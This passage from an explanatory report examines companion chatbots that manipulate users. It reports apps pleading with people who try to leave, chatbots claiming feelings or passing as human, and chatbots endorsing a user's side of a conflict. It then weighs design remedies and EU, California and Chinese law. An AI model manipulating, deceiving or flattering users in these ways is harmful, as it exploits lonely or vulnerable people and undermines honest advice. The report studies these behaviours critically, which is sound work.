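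Flourish suggests that an app with a different aim can behave differently. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the study. De Freitas and colleagues predicted that it wouldn't manipulate people who were leaving. But it is only one app, and nobody has shown that its purpose is the reason for its behaviour.

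### Changing how the system talks

Making a chatbot less like a friend can reduce people's attachment to it, but the effect depends on how warm it remains. Attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial peaked at moderate warmth, so a developer who toned down an effusive chatbot to a moderately warm one could make people more attached to it. Making a chatbot very cold has drawbacks too. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

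Designers may do better to remove particular cues, starting with false ones such as claims to have feelings or a childhood. Users might lose little of practical value, because warm versions were no more helpful than cold ones, though the trial doesn't show which cues matter most. Restricting the chatbot's memory looks less promising, because memory had little effect on most outcomes. Even people whose chatbot remembered nothing rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones.

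A more precise remedy is to acknowledge a feeling without endorsing the view that comes with it. A chatbot could tell Anna, "It hurt that he forgot, and you're tired of being the only one who remembers. I've heard only your side, and his children heard what you called him." Cheng's team found that a friendlier tone made no significant difference to people's judgement of a conflict, which suggests that designers can remove the approval and keep the kindness. The loneliness experiments suggest that the kindness, rather than the approval, comforts people.

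No trial has tested these two findings together. A direct test would need to compare four versions of a chatbot, offering acknowledgement, endorsement, both or neither. If acknowledgement reduced loneliness while endorsement reduced willingness to apologise, developers could keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm. If people felt heard only when the chatbot also agreed with them, it would sometimes have to choose between comforting them and being candid, and the argument about paternalism would become much harder to settle.

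Reminding users that they are talking to a machine prevents one kind of deception, and probably makes the conversation only slightly less comforting. In the loneliness experiment, 32 people wrongly believed that the chatbot was a person. Their loneliness fell by 9.9 points, compared with 6.8 for those who knew it was a chatbot, but they had also been lonelier to begin with. Reminders are unlikely to prevent attachment, since the participants in Kirk's trial knew they were talking to an AI and became attached anyway. Kirk and colleagues recall that the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, had watched him work on it for months, but still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

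Letting users choose a chatbot's tone respects their autonomy and helps people who find compliments irritating. Large AI companies already offer such settings. But a warmer setting can change what people later want from AI, so someone who picks it during a bad week might never want to change it. Companies could ask users to confirm the choice now and then, preferably not during an argument. They could also let users decide how gently a chatbot disagrees without letting them turn off disagreement by accident.

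### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, as quoted by Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Because the effect is enough, the ban applies even without intent to manipulate, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In that respect it resembles a definition of exploitation that doesn't require intent.

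But the ban applies only where significant harm is reasonably likely, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains. Manipulative farewells may well fit the Act's description of manipulative techniques, as De Freitas and colleagues write, but holding someone for another minute is not significant harm. An app that kept a depressed teenager awake night after night would be a much stronger case. A separate ban, with the same harm test, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It would plainly protect the teenager. Whether it protects a lonely adult depends on whether loneliness counts as a social situation. A chatbot that merely tells Anna she was right would probably fall outside both bans.

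California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower and more concrete. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and regulates "companion chatbots", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If such a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, its operator must say clearly that it isn't. The operator must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that people injured by a violation can sue.

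An operator that let its chatbot pass for a person would violate these duties. But they wouldn't stop an openly artificial companion from begging an adult to stay or agreeing with everything she said. In July 2026, a bill to amend the section on operators' duties was still before a state assembly committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

It also matters which products count as companions. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period* lists exclusions for chatbots used solely for purposes such as customer service, research or productivity. A general assistant such as ChatGPT has many other uses, so it may well be covered. Whether the law covers general assistants is important because most people who seek companionship from AI use them. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of British adults, 68% did so, and only 5% used products designed for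 companionship.

China's rules address emotional dependence more directly. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the rules apply to services offered to the public that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuous emotional interaction. *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an article published by Fudan University, names users' emotional dependence among the growing risks that form the background to the rules.

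Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them, which could oblige a company to act when someone is clearly in trouble. Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. That would prohibit an app from hiding the exit or ignoring a request to stop, but it less clearly prohibits a plea to stay. In the experiment with Jessie, a prominent button to end the conversation appeared right after the plea, and people still stayed longer.
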